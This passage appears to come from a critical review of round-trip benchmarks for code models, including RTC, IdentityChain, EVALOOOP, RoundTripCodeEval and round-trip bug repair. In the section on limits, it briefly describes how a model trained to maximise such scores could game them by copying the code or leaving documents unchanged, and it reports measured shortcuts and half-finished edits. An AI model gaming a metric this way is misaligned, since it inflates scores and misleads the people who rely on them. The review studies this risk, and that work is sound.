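Allamanis and colleagues considered whether RTC and pass@1 rise together only because larger models do better at everything. They answer that the two scores still rise together across the three PaLM 2 models, which have the same number of parameters, so size cannot be the whole explanation. But three models would fall into the same order on both measures by chance one time in six, and better training, like greater size, can improve many abilities at once.

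General ability can produce close agreement even between tests of different skills. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests their grasp of emotions. RTC's agreement with pass@1 on ARCADE is barely higher, at 0.81.

On HumanEval, RTC and pass@1 also require the same functions and run the same tests on the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that scoring by an AI judge made two benchmarks more alike than covering the same subject did. Unit tests are a different kind of scoring, so the finding may not apply directly, but it is a reason to expect some agreement between RTC and pass@1 from their shared format alone.

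More importantly, the second half of a round trip is almost the same task as pass@1, since in both a model reads a description and writes a function. A model that gets better at this will improve on both scores even if its descriptions stay the same. In the first version's figures, the score without any description already has a correlation of 0.72 with pass@1. Five models are too few to rely on that number much, but it shows that RTC and pass@1 could agree fairly well even if the descriptions contributed nothing.

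Muennighoff and colleagues found that some models that can write code fail to describe it. StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 had pass@1 scores of 33.6% and 35.9% on Python, similar to several other models in the comparison. Both scored zero on the round trip because they wrote more code when the researchers asked for an explanation. GPT-4 dropped from 86.6% on pass@1 to 64.6% on the round trip. A high correlation between RTC and pass@1 is therefore likely only among models that can already write a description.

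Agreement with pass@1 is little evidence that a model understands the code it reads, since pass@1 never requires a model to read a program. A model could score 100% on pass@1 without being able to predict a program's output, notice a change in its behaviour or state its purpose. The lift is better evidence, because it rises only when something in the description helps the model regenerate the code, though Allamanis and colleagues call it a weak measure of the ability to describe code.

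They conclude more broadly from the correlation that RTC is "a valid metric that reflects the real-world performance of LLMs". They also use it to contrast RTC with IdentityChain, an earlier test whose developers treat self-consistency as separate from accuracy. But they measured the correlation on two collections with human-written descriptions, and RTC is meant to test models on code that has none. Without those descriptions, nobody can calculate pass@1 to check whether the correlation still holds.

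### Code from 58 software projects

To try RTC on ordinary software, the team collected 77 open-source Python projects whose tests all passed. They sampled stretches of one or more statements, between 32 and 384 characters long, from code that the tests run. They then deleted each stretch, reran the tests, and discarded the stretches whose deletion caused no failures, which were about 40% of the sample.

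That figure illustrates a weakness of unit tests, which can run a line of code without checking anything that depends on it. Without the filter, a model could have passed in those places by writing nothing. The filter ensures that the tests fail when the code is missing, but they may still pass code with a subtle fault, such as the missing `set` in `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

The team took up to 100 stretches of code from each project and dropped projects with fewer than 80. They report 5,961 samples from 58 projects, but the limit of 100 per project would allow only 5,800. A chart in the paper's first version lists 60 projects, which would fit the total. The team gave the models at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code so that models able to read long files would have no advantage.

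Scores varied widely from project to project. Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano 2 both did very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms for teaching. The lowest score was on jedi, a library that analyses Python code to suggest completions. The two models' scores across projects had a correlation of 0.75, so projects that were hard for one were usually hard for the other.

Allamanis and colleagues conclude that HumanEval and ARCADE miss much of the variety in real software. That seems right, but the spread in RTC may not come only from how difficult the code is. Projects also differ in how strict their tests are, and lenient tests raise RTC. Memorization may also contribute, because textbook algorithms are common online and these particular versions are public too, so a model may have seen them many times in training.

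The lift removes only part of the effect of memory. If a model can complete familiar code from the lines around it, it will do so with or without a description, and the lift will be low. But a correct and suitably abstract description such as "binary search" can prompt the model to recall a complete algorithm that the surrounding lines did not bring up. The lift then counts in full, even though the regenerated code comes from memory.

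The average lift across the projects was 7.0 points for Nano 2 and 21.5 for Pro. In the paper's first version, the lifts on HumanEval were 3.7 and 12.0, and the team attributed the difference to HumanEval's informative function headers. The published version's HumanEval figures give Pro a lift of 19.6, much closer to its 21.5 on the projects. The explanation may still be correct, but Pro's results no longer provide much evidence for it.

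### One description in three

The paper examines one example closely, from more-itertools, a library of tools for working through sequences. The function in question goes through a list of items and returns those that have not appeared among the last n. It keeps the last n items in a queue called `window`, and `counts` records how many times each of them occurs there. The model, Gemini Pro, had to describe and then regenerate these lines, shown here with one variable renamed:

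```python
if len(window) == n:
    oldest = window[0]
    if counts[oldest] == 1:
        del counts[oldest]
    else:
        counts[oldest] -= 1
```

When the window is full, the next item will push out the oldest one. This code lowers the oldest item's count in advance, or deletes the count if it was 1.

One description lists the steps of the inner lines in order: take the first value in the window, then remove its count if the count is 1, or reduce the count otherwise. The description is accurate but omits the opening condition that the window must be full. The regenerated code therefore runs these steps for every item, including the first, when the window is still empty. Python stops with an error because there is no value to take.

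Another description includes the condition, with an instruction to discard the oldest item once the window is full and update the counts. The regenerated code passes, although it removes the oldest item from the window, while the original only looks at it. The change is harmless because Python drops the oldest item from this kind of queue anyway when a new one arrives.

The remaining description is wrong. It is a single formula that picks out the newest item in the window, and the regenerated code repeats the formula. With one success out of three, the RTC for these lines is 1/3.

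Allamanis and colleagues picked this example because it shows common kinds of failure. Descriptions often left out an important part of the logic, or listed low-level operations and missed the idea behind them. The second problem was more common with short pieces of code. In both failures here, the regenerated code follows its description, so both errors came from the describing step. Only reading the descriptions reveals this, because the score would also be 1/3 if the descriptions had been perfect and the regenerating step had failed twice.

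The successful example has problems too. The phrase "discard the oldest element" could mean removing the item or only its count, and both readings work because of a detail elsewhere in the function. The model could also see the rest of the function when it wrote the new code, including a sentence that states the function's purpose, and that context probably contributed to the success. The description is 136 characters long and the first failed one is 150, so the team can't have enforced the 128-character cap when it produced this example.

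### Describing a change to the code

The team also adapted RTC to edits. A model gets the code before and after a change and describes the change. It then has to produce the new code from the old code and the description. The test used 1,000 examples from CodeReviewer, a collection of edits that programmers made on GitHub in response to reviewers' comments. The examples had no unit tests, so the model's edit counted as correct only if it matched the programmer's character for character.

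By that standard, Nano 2 scored 5.2% and Pro 12.9%. Almost all of this was lift, at 4.8 and 12.4 points, because a model told only to edit some code is unlikely to make the same edit. Measures of overlapping text such as BLEU couldn't separate the models, which scored 72.3 and 73.7, because most of the code stays the same in an edit and a model that changes nothing also scores well. Exact matching is too strict, since it rejects correct edits with trivial differences and penalizes longer code. Nano 2's outputs averaged 303 characters where it had at least one match and 454 where it had none.

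Allamanis and colleagues argue that RTC is more reliable here than comparing descriptions with the reviewers' comments, many of which don't fit the edit. In one case, the reviewer asked the programmer to check whether a program had finished, but the edit replaced the address "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". Pro's three descriptions all mentioned the address, and all led to the right edit.

However, the models reproduced the edit more often from the reviewers' comments than from their own descriptions, even though the reviewers wrote before the edit existed and the models had seen it. With the comments, Nano 2 succeeded 11.7% of the time and Pro 19.4%. The two procedures sampled differently, which may account for some of the gap. Some comments also contain the answer, such as one that proposes the exact function call the programmer then used.

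### Limits, and what later researchers did with the score

One of the three limits Allamanis and colleagues list is that RTC is only as reliable as its test of equivalence, and a weak test can produce arbitrary results. Some later researchers avoid this problem by changing the task. For example, in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) have models compress and restore data, and only an exact copy counts as success.

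Another limit is that RTC measures two skills together. If a model can't produce a plausible description, the score doesn't measure how well it writes code from one. This matters to anyone who needs only one of the skills, such as a company that wants to document its old programs but not regenerate them.

The third limit is recitation, the extreme case of copying, in which the description repeats the code. The RTC formula does not reward plain language, and copying is the easiest way to keep all the information. Allamanis and colleagues assume "reasonably" trained models that follow instructions, and warn of recitation mainly where someone trains a model to maximise RTC. But in 2023, StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 had already responded with code when asked for an explanation, without being trained to maximise RTC.

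Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) repeated this warning in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which extended the approach to 19 more recent models. Their round trips edit documents in 52 fields, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into several files and then merging them again. They point out that a model trained on such tasks could learn to leave the document unchanged, or to keep a copy of the original in its output. They suggest rewarding the model for following the instruction as well as for preserving the content.

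They also checked how often models took shortcuts without being trained to, which Allamanis and colleagues had not measured. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, classified 12,409 editing steps. In 93.8% of them, the model had at least partly carried out the instruction. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, and a half-finished edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The check covered edits to documents, and models may behave differently when summarising code.

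Laban and colleagues are less convincing on compensating errors. They argue that models behave too randomly to make errors that cancel systematically, and report that low scores reflected real damage whenever they inspected them. But errors that cancel produce high scores, so inspecting low scores wouldn't reveal them. Errors could also cancel systematically if a model always treated `sorted` as putting the largest value first, because it would make the same mistake in both directions. Laban and colleagues agree with Allamanis and colleagues that the two steps are coupled, so a high score doesn't prove that the first step went well, and a low one doesn't show which step failed.

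*Patched RTC* (Sharma, 2024) instead uses the score to check a model's answers as the model works. The model answers a request, such as one to fix a security flaw, then writes a new request that should lead to the same answer and answers that too. If the two answers are similar enough, the first one passes. The model judges the similarity itself for most tasks, but for code changes the two versions must match exactly.

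Patched RTC lacks an important safeguard of the original RTC, which starts from working code that passes its tests. Patched RTC instead starts from an answer that may be wrong, and a model can reproduce a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Sharma compared Patched RTC scores with those from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates answers, and found a correlation of 0.81 over five models. GPT-4o ranked first of the five on Arena-Hard-Auto, with 79.2, but third on Patched RTC, with 44.2, behind Llama 3 70B, which scored much lower on Arena-Hard-Auto. Sharma's explanation is that Patched RTC measures how well a model can reproduce its own answers, which people may not value in the same way.

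A more direct test used 106 known security flaws. After each attempted fix, a separate program scanned the code to see whether the flaw was gone. The flaw was fixed in 55.2% of the answers that passed the round trip and 42.1% of those that failed. These percentages match 48 out of 87 and 8 out of 19. With only 19 answers in the failing group, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Two more successful fixes in that group would have raised its rate to 52.6%.

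Even if the difference is real, 39 of the 87 flaws remained after a fix that passed. Sharma describes the score as a measure of consistency and robustness, and acknowledges that it doesn't strictly measure correctness, since there is no right answer to compare with.

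## IdentityChain and RoundTripCodeEval: repeated round trips and exact inversion

Like Patched RTC, IdentityChain starts from a model's own answer, but it also records whether that answer was right and repeats the round trip several times. Min, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a model whose code and descriptions stop matching doesn't understand the meaning they are supposed to share. Maveli and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from RoundTripCodeEval, which uses no descriptions and instead tests whether models can compress data and restore it exactly.

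### A chain that starts from a specification

An IdentityChain test begins with a description that a person wrote, such as "return the second-largest distinct value". The model writes a program from it, describes that program, writes a new program from its own description, and so on. With d₀ for the human description, D for describing and G for writing code, the chain is:

$$c_0 = G(d_0), \qquad d_{i+1} = D(c_i), \qquad c_{i+1} = G(d_{i+1})$$

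The model is self-consistent for d₀ if no later step changes the meaning:

$$\mathrm{sem}(c_i) = \mathrm{sem}(d_{i+1}) = \mathrm{sem}(c_{i+1}) \quad \text{for all } i \ge 0$$

Here sem is the behaviour of a program or the behaviour a description specifies. The condition leaves out d₀, so the first program doesn't have to be right. If the model overlooks "distinct" and writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, then describes this as "the second-largest value, counting repeats" and writes the same program again, it is self-consistent but wrong. Strong self-consistency also requires sem(d₀) = sem(c₀).

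Because a chain can't run forever, Min and colleagues stop it after n steps and report two scores. SCₙ is the share of problems in which every program after the first behaved like the one before it. SSCₙ is the share in which this was true and the first program was also correct.

IdentityChain compares two programs with a Test Output Match score, which measures how often they give the same output on the same test inputs. The score also works for wrong programs, and it can distinguish two that fail the same test in different ways. If both programs stop with an error, their full error messages must be identical to count as a match. A test on the list [7, 7] would therefore count `second_largest` and the version that uses `max` as different, because both stop with an error but their messages differ.

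To keep the model from guessing from context, the team also replaced every function name with "func" after the first program. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that didn't do what its name suggested, then described it based on the name, not the code. With the name hidden, it described the code correctly.

Finally, the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the same input gives the same output. Once a program or description repeats word for word, the rest of the chain must repeat too, and the test can stop early.

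### Where the chains break

The final paper lists results for 13 models, although its abstract still gives eleven, the number in its first version, *Beyond Accuracy* (2023). The team used 163 HumanEval problems, with an average of 16.5 tests each, and 257 MBPP problems. The table gives some of the HumanEval results, in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | SC₁ | SC₅ | SSC₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
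| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 84.0 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 13B | 30.7 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 17.8 |
| StarChat-Beta | 25.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 7B | 16.0 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 4.3 |

SCₙ can't rise with n, because a chain that has broken once counts as broken from then on. Min and colleagues emphasise that every model became less consistent as the chain got longer, but the size and timing of the fall are more informative. Most of it comes in the first round trip. GPT-3.5 lost 43.6 points there and 6.1 over the next four, while GPT-4 lost 16.0 and then 7.9. The curves are nearly flat after the third step. A single round trip therefore finds most of the failures that a chain of five finds, at least for these models and short functions.

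The team read through broken chains and identified three weaknesses. Models overlooked data types. For example, one program checked that three inputs were all integers, but the description called them "numbers". Models also missed behaviour that the code only implies. One program returned −1 if it found no even number, and the description left this out. Some descriptions explained the code correctly but included made-up examples with the wrong output. The paper illustrates each weakness with one or two cases and gives no counts, so it's unclear which was most common.

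In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct program from a human description and described that program correctly, but then wrote a wrong program from its own description. Min and colleagues conclude that it doesn't grasp the underlying meaning. The example shows that GPT-3.5's success depended on the phrasing, since it had already solved the same problem from the human description. That is a real weakness, but it fits equally well with a partial understanding that some phrasings bring out and others don't.

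The test also assumes that errors rarely cancel out. Min and colleagues argue that if a description is wrong, the next program is very unlikely to behave exactly like the last one. They checked this for one round trip by GPT-3.5, with people judging whether each description matched the code. Agreement between the programs' test outputs had a correlation of 0.46 with those judgements. Comparing the programs' text did worse, at 0.29 for exact matches and 0.18 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. Comparing test outputs was therefore the best automatic measure they tried, but a correlation of 0.46 is far too weak to make it a reliable check on a description. The correlation may be weak partly because the judges marked a description as wrong if any of its examples was wrong, while a model writing code can ignore a bad example and follow the prose.

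### Self-consistency and accuracy

Min and colleagues claim that self-consistency is a different property from accuracy, which is true by definition. A model that answers every request with `sorted(xs)[-2]` would have perfect measured self-consistency, because every program in its chains would be identical, but its accuracy would be close to zero.

The paper also argues that accuracy and self-consistency diverge in practice, though its evidence varies in strength. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are three points apart on pass@1 but almost 26 apart on SC₅. StarChat-Beta is more accurate than the 7B version of Code Llama-Instruct but less consistent on both benchmarks. The paper also points out that the 7B version of StarCoderBase scores higher on SSC₅ than the 15B version, but on HumanEval the scores are 8.6% and 8.0%, a difference of one problem out of 163. In a better example, which appears in the table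 but isn't discussed in the paper, GPT-4-Turbo solved ten more problems than GPT-4 but stayed consistent on 13 fewer.

Allamanis and colleagues answered with their correlation of 0.96 between RTC and pass@1, which suggests that a round-trip score follows accuracy closely. In IdentityChain's results, SC₅ and pass@1 have similar correlations across 13 models, 0.92 on HumanEval and 0.93 on MBPP. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the four commercial models and the nine openly available ones. Among those nine, it drops to 0.51 on HumanEval and 0.71 on MBPP. So both tests can separate strong models from weak ones, but neither ranks similar models the way pass@1 does.

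The two scores also differ because RTC starts from working code, while IdentityChain starts from whatever the model wrote. Under RTC, a regenerated program passes only if it is correct by the original code's tests, so the model that always writes `sorted(xs)[-2]` would fail nearly every time. SCₙ gives full credit for preserving a mistake. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistently wrong, which is why they also report SSCₙ. They add that consistency from a given description doesn't imply consistency from a given program, or the reverse. A strong correlation for RTC therefore doesn't refute their claim about SCₙ.

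Their scores also show how often a stable chain is a correct one. GPT-4 stayed consistent for five steps on 124 problems. Its first program was right in 104 of them and wrong in the other 20. Chains survived for 104 of the 122 problems it solved at first, but only for 20 of the 41 it got wrong. Consistency is therefore evidence of correctness, but someone who accepted GPT-4's stable answers without running tests would have accepted a wrong program about one time in six.

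### Drift over longer chains

*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar loop with 96 models, some much stronger than those in IdentityChain. It used MBPP problems with about 35 times the usual number of tests. Each chain ran for up to ten loops and ended at the first wrong program. Over ten loops, the share of problems with a passing program typically fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points, depending on the model.

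In their main example, OpenAI's o3-mini has to write a program that checks whether a list is a complete run of consecutive integers with no duplicates. Its first program compares the length of the list with the range it covers, so it correctly rejects [1, 2, 2, 3]. By the fifth loop, the description requires an unbroken sequence from the minimum to the maximum but doesn't mention duplicates. The new program converts the list to a set, which discards the second 2, so it accepts the same list. This program does match its description, but the description has lost a condition, much as "the second largest value" loses the word "distinct". Fang and colleagues instead call the new description equivalent to the old one and attribute the error to the model losing track of the task.

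They rank the models by a score called Average Sustainable Loops:

$$\mathrm{ASL} = \frac{1}{M\,T} \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \, i^2 \, s_i$$

M is the maximum number of loops, ten, T is the number of problems, and nᵢ is the number of problems that lasted exactly i loops. The factor sᵢ, between 0 and 1, reflects GPT-4 Turbo's rating of how similar the descriptions were when the chain failed. Because the number of loops is squared, a problem that lasts five loops scores at most 2.5, while one that lasts all ten scores 10. The score is therefore not an average number of loops, despite its name.

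A problem that the model fails at the outset scores zero, so ASL can't exceed ten times pass@1. Fang and colleagues highlight Qwen3-235B, an open model that ranked second, behind Claude Opus 4, despite a lower pass@1 than OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Its pass@1 of 78.9% allows a maximum ASL of 7.89, and it scored 7.69, so it lost very little of its initial performance.

They suggest that such stability may indicate deeper comprehension rather than memorisation, but their setup makes that hard to judge. In the o3-mini example, the prompt in the fifth loop still contains the function's name, `check_Consecutive`, and a sample test. A model that remembers this MBPP problem could write the right program each time even if its own description had become vague. IdentityChain removes the first clue by replacing the function's name with "func".

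Prose drifts in the same way, with no tests to stop it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording and fact build up when a model repeatedly translates a news article into another language and back. But research reviewed in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing often ends with a model alternating between two versions of a text, and that repeated rewriting of code also tends to converge. This may be why IdentityChain's curves flatten after three steps. Once a description has lost the word "distinct", for example, "the second largest value" leads to `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which leads back to "the second largest value". A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model preserves meaning well or that its descriptions have become simple enough to survive more round trips.

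### Compressing and restoring data

RoundTripCodeEval, which Maveli and colleagues published in July 2026, uses procedures that someone designed to be reversible. An encoder compresses a piece of text, and a decoder restores it. The model sees the code for one of the two and has to work out the result without running anything. Run-length encoding, the simplest of the four methods in the test, replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2". That gives four tasks:

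| Task | The model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compress | "aaabbbcc" and the encoder | a3b3c2 |
| Compress by inversion | "aaabbbcc" and the decoder | a3b3c2 |
| Restore | "a3b3c2" and the decoder | aaabbbcc |
| Restore by inversion | "a3b3c2" and the encoder | aaabbbcc |

The other methods involve more bookkeeping. LZW builds a dictionary of sequences that have already appeared and outputs a single number when one recurs. Arithmetic encoding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1 by repeatedly narrowing an interval. Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter codes, which it reads off a tree built from the character counts. The 250 inputs include repeated letters, lines from server logs, configuration files and small tables.

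Maveli and colleagues tested 15 openly available models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. Models with fewer than about 4 billion parameters scored near zero on almost everything. The best was QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that reasons at length before answering. The table gives its scores in percent, before and after extra training. A problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is right.

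| Method | Compress | Compress by inversion | Restore | Restore by inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 → 80.0 | 66.8 → 86.0 | 53.2 → 76.5 | 61.2 → 86.0 |
| LZW | 18.0 → 87.5 | 18.7 → 87.5 | 12.6 → 62.5 | 15.4 → 62.5 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 → 78.6 | 41.6 → 84.6 | 2.3 → 30.8 | 2.9 → 23.1 |
| Huffman | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7.9 → 35.0 | 11.1 → 50.0 |

Only Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, compressed any input correctly with Huffman coding, and it got just one of 250 right when it worked from the decoder. Part of the difficulty may be that characters with equal counts can swap codes without making the result any longer, but only one of these encodings matches the reference.

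The paper's conclusions about "current LLMs" go well beyond these models, which were far behind the best available in July 2026. The prompt also told models to answer without any explanation or reasoning. QwQ-32B reasons before answering anyway, but models that don't had to produce a long compressed string directly. This difference may explain some of QwQ-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same size and tokenizer.

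### Whether inversion requires understanding

Maveli and colleagues argue that a model can often predict a program's output from familiar patterns, but that inversion "cannot be solved by local pattern matching alone". They think a model can run a decoder backwards only if it has a consistent internal picture of how the procedure works.

If inversion demanded something extra, models should do worse on it, and some did. On run-length compression, deepseek-coder-33b scored 9.6% when given the encoder and 0.8% when given only the decoder. But QwQ-32B, before the extra training, did better by inversion in seven of eight comparisons and scored zero both ways in the eighth. The paper's explanation for run-length and arithmetic encoding is that the decoder is easier to invert than the encoder is to follow step by step.

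Recall is at least as plausible an explanation. These are textbook methods, and a model that recognises an LZW decoder can remember how LZW compression works without inverting anything. For run-length encoding, it doesn't even need to recognise the code, because the prompt identifies the result as an "RLE-compressed string" and specifies a list of characters and counts. That sentence alone could be enough for a model to compress "aaabbbcc". Withholding the function and scoring the answers again would measure this, as the lift does for RTC, but Maveli and colleagues report no such control. An unfamiliar procedure, such as a run-length code that stores each count plus one, would test inversion better.

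The inputs that models found easiest support the same conclusion. For LZW, these were "QWERTYUIOP", the same letters backwards, "FOX BROWN LAZY QUICK JUMPS", "ITBVUUVBTI" and "MHYRFFRYHM". None of them repeats a pair of adjacent characters, so LZW never uses the entries it adds to its dictionary, and the correct output is the standard code for each character in order. A model can get these right in both directions by converting between characters and numbers one at a time, which is a very local pattern. Sixteen of 20 models succeeded on "QWERTYUIOP", while none succeeded on the hardest inputs, such as log entries.

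Some failures don't reveal much about understanding either. The printed prompts for restoring run-length-encoded text tell the model to answer in the format of the compressed list, although the correct answer is the original text. A model that followed this instruction would be marked wrong.

For arithmetic encoding, the paper reports that QwQ-32B's score falls from 27.6% when compressing to 2.3% when restoring, and attributes the drop to fragile calculations. But the scoring is stricter for restoring, which requires every character to be correct. A compressed answer counts as exact if it is within 0.001 of the right number, and the first few characters of the text largely determine those leading digits. The reference code also stores the result as an ordinary Python decimal number, which holds about 16 significant digits. That is enough to identify "QWERTYUIOP" but not a typical configuration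 file of a hundred characters, so even running the decoder perfectly would not recover the file.

### Extra training and self-revision

For the extra training, Maveli and colleagues recorded every step as the reference programs ran. They used another model to turn these records into plain-language reasoning, then trained QwQ-32B on fewer than 100 such examples for each method. They describe the improvement as modest and conclude that the model learned the surface form of the reasoning but not how to invert a procedure.

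The scores don't fit that description well. LZW compression rose from 18.0% to 87.5%, and restoring by inversion rose from 15.4% to 62.5%. The paper illustrates its point about inverse tasks with the 30.8% for restoring arithmetic-encoded text, but in that task the model has the decoder, so it doesn't have to invert anything. A gap between compressing and restoring persists after training, and it runs in opposite directions for arithmetic and Huffman coding.

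The gains are uncertain. The training examples came from the benchmark's own 250 inputs, and the later scores seem to be based on very few of the inputs not used for training. For instance, the figures of 78.6% and 30.8% match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 13. The team also discarded long records, which made longer inputs more likely to drop out, so the remaining test may have been easier than the original.

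In another experiment, on some of the arithmetic-encoding inputs, QwQ-32B criticised its own answer, decided whether to keep it, and rewrote it if necessary, for up to two rounds. The first round helped, especially with inversion, and the second added little. The first gain is probably overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the listed settings also allowed at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, against 16,384 in the main test. A model that needs pages of working to track an interval could hardly fit them in that limit, so the limit may explain the plateau as much as the model's ability does.

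### What exact recovery gains and loses

When a round trip must recover its input exactly, nobody has to decide whether two programs are equivalent or whether the tests are strict enough, as they would if it went through a description. The intermediate result also has only one correct form, so Maveli and colleagues can score encoding and decoding separately. This scoring catches a "compressor" that leaves the text unchanged, and a wrong encoding that a matching decoding error would turn back into the original. IdentityChain can't check its descriptions this way, because a program has many good descriptions.

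The abstract states that models often pass the individual tasks but fail the combined round trip. This finding would connect the paper most directly to self-consistency, but its tables can't support it because they give scores only for the separate halves.

The test also covers only one of the abilities that people call understanding, which is predicting what a program does on a given input. It doesn't require stating the program's purpose or choosing which details matter. A programmer who could explain Huffman coding perfectly would still probably make a mistake when compressing a long log entry by hand, and exact matching would give that attempt the same score as one by someone who didn't know the algorithm at all.

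Most ordinary code can't be tested this way either, because it has no inverse. `second_largest` returns 5 for [5, 2, 9] and for many other lists, so the 5 isn't enough to recover the list. Maveli and colleagues point out that any function becomes reversible if its output includes its input. However complicated the function is, the inverse then only returns that input, which is again copying.

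## Program repair: round trips that remove bugs

A round trip normally fails if the new program behaves differently from the old one, but if the old program has a bug, the difference may be an improvement. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether round trips would remove bugs without anyone telling the model to fix anything.

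One of their examples is a Java function that compares the scores of some games with a person's guesses. It should return how far off each guess was, but it divides the score by the guess. The main line changed like this:

```java
result[i] = Math.floorDiv(game[i], guess[i]);  // before
result[i] = Math.abs(game[i] - guess[i]);      // after
```

In between, the model described the result as "the difference between the two arrays". This is wrong about the original code, which contains no subtraction, and it omits part of the fix. If the score is 0 and the guess is 4, plain subtraction gives −4, while the correct answer is 4. The bug disappeared because the description wrongly introduced subtraction and the regeneration step then added `Math.abs`, by a lucky or well-informed guess.

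### Why a bug might disappear

The team hypothesizes that models regress toward the mean. A model learns from huge amounts of code and tends to write whatever is most probable in a given context. If most code is correct, a bug is an unusual pattern, and each half of the round trip should replace unusual patterns with more common ones.

The idea rests on *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), which studied bug fixes in ten Java projects. Code with bugs tended to be harder for a statistical language model to predict, and it became more predictable after programmers fixed it. But this is only a tendency, and Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues overstate it when they write that frequent code patterns are bug-free, since some mistakes are common.

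Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* that models repeat such mistakes. They gave seven models the beginning of a real Java file, up to a line that had once contained a bug, and had them write the next line. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical one. For GPT-4o, the figure was 82.61%. Where programmers have already made a mistake, the most typical continuation is often the bug. The results are weak evidence about ordinary code, however, because the researchers chose only such places and compared the lines' text without running them.

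### How the team tested it

The nine models ranged from PLBART, with 140 million parameters, to GPT-4. All are old by now, and none had been trained specifically to repair code. The 423 bugs came from four Java collections. Two are versions of Defects4J, which contains real bugs from open-source projects. The third, QuixBugs, has 40 classic algorithms with one bug each, from a contest that gave programmers a minute to find the fix. For the fourth, HumanEval-Java, other researchers translated the HumanEval problems into Java by hand and planted a bug in each. The team used only bugs fixable by editing one continuous stretch of code.

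On the route through English, the GPT models wrote a Javadoc, the standard form of comment for a Java function. They then wrote the function again from the Javadoc and the original signature, which contains the function's name and inputs. For each bug, a model wrote five descriptions and, according to the count in the paper's results, two new functions from each. The team counted a bug as fixed if at least one of these ten candidates passed all the tests.

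| Route and model | Defects4J 1.2 (130 bugs) | Defects4J 2.0 (89) | QuixBugs (40) | HumanEval-Java (164) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C#, PLBART | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C#, CodeT5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C++, TransCoder | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Python, TransCoder | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| English, PLBART | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| English, CodeT5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| English, StarCoderBase | 9.2 | 6.3 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
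| English, GPT-3.5 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 84 |
| English, GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 5 | 33 | 90 |
| English, GPT-4 | 17 | 7 | 27 | 100 |

The figures for the open models are averages over ten runs, while each GPT model had one run. Passing the tests was a fairly good sign of a real fix on HumanEval-Java, where the team also read the candidates by hand and accepted 97 of GPT-4's 100 fixes.

### English and programming languages as the halfway point

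Most of English's large lead over a programming language in the table comes from the choice of models, because the team ran the GPT models only through English to save money. Only PLBART and CodeT5 were run through both. PLBART fixed one bug through C# and seven through English, and CodeT5 fixed about three and nine. Both models did better through English, but they fixed very few bugs either way.

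Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues attribute the difference to how literally models translate between similar languages. A translation from Java into C# and back can keep nearly every name and operation, including the faulty one. They cite TransCoder as support because it fixed more bugs when translating through Python than through C++, which is closer to Java. But the totals were about nine and seven, a difference too small to confirm the explanation.

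*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate faulty contest programs between 11 programming languages. Of 4,318 test cases with wrong answers, 3,881 had the same outcome after translation, and very few wrong answers became right. In all 3,021 cases where the program was too slow, it remained too slow. Translation did remove many compilation errors. For example, a missing semicolon in C doesn't matter once the program is in Python.

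So a capable model keeps faulty logic when it translates, which is what a company would want when moving an old system to a new language. Luo and colleagues therefore told the model to fix the program while it was in the other language, and then translated it back. This raised the share of Rust bugs fixed within ten attempts by 22 percentage points. Translating back undid only 7.56% of the fixes, because translation preserves correct logic too.

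### Compared with direct repair

Round trips fixed fewer bugs overall than methods designed for repair. In an earlier study, the larger InCoder model repaired 188 of the 423 bugs after training on bug fixes. Without that training, the same model fixed 73 through round trips via English, even with the results of all ten runs combined.

The team gives more weight to the 46 bugs that round trips fixed but models trained for repair had missed. The larger InCoder fixed 24 of them, including 16 in HumanEval-Java. Pooling ten runs also raises this count, since a method with many attempts will fix some bugs by chance that another method misses.

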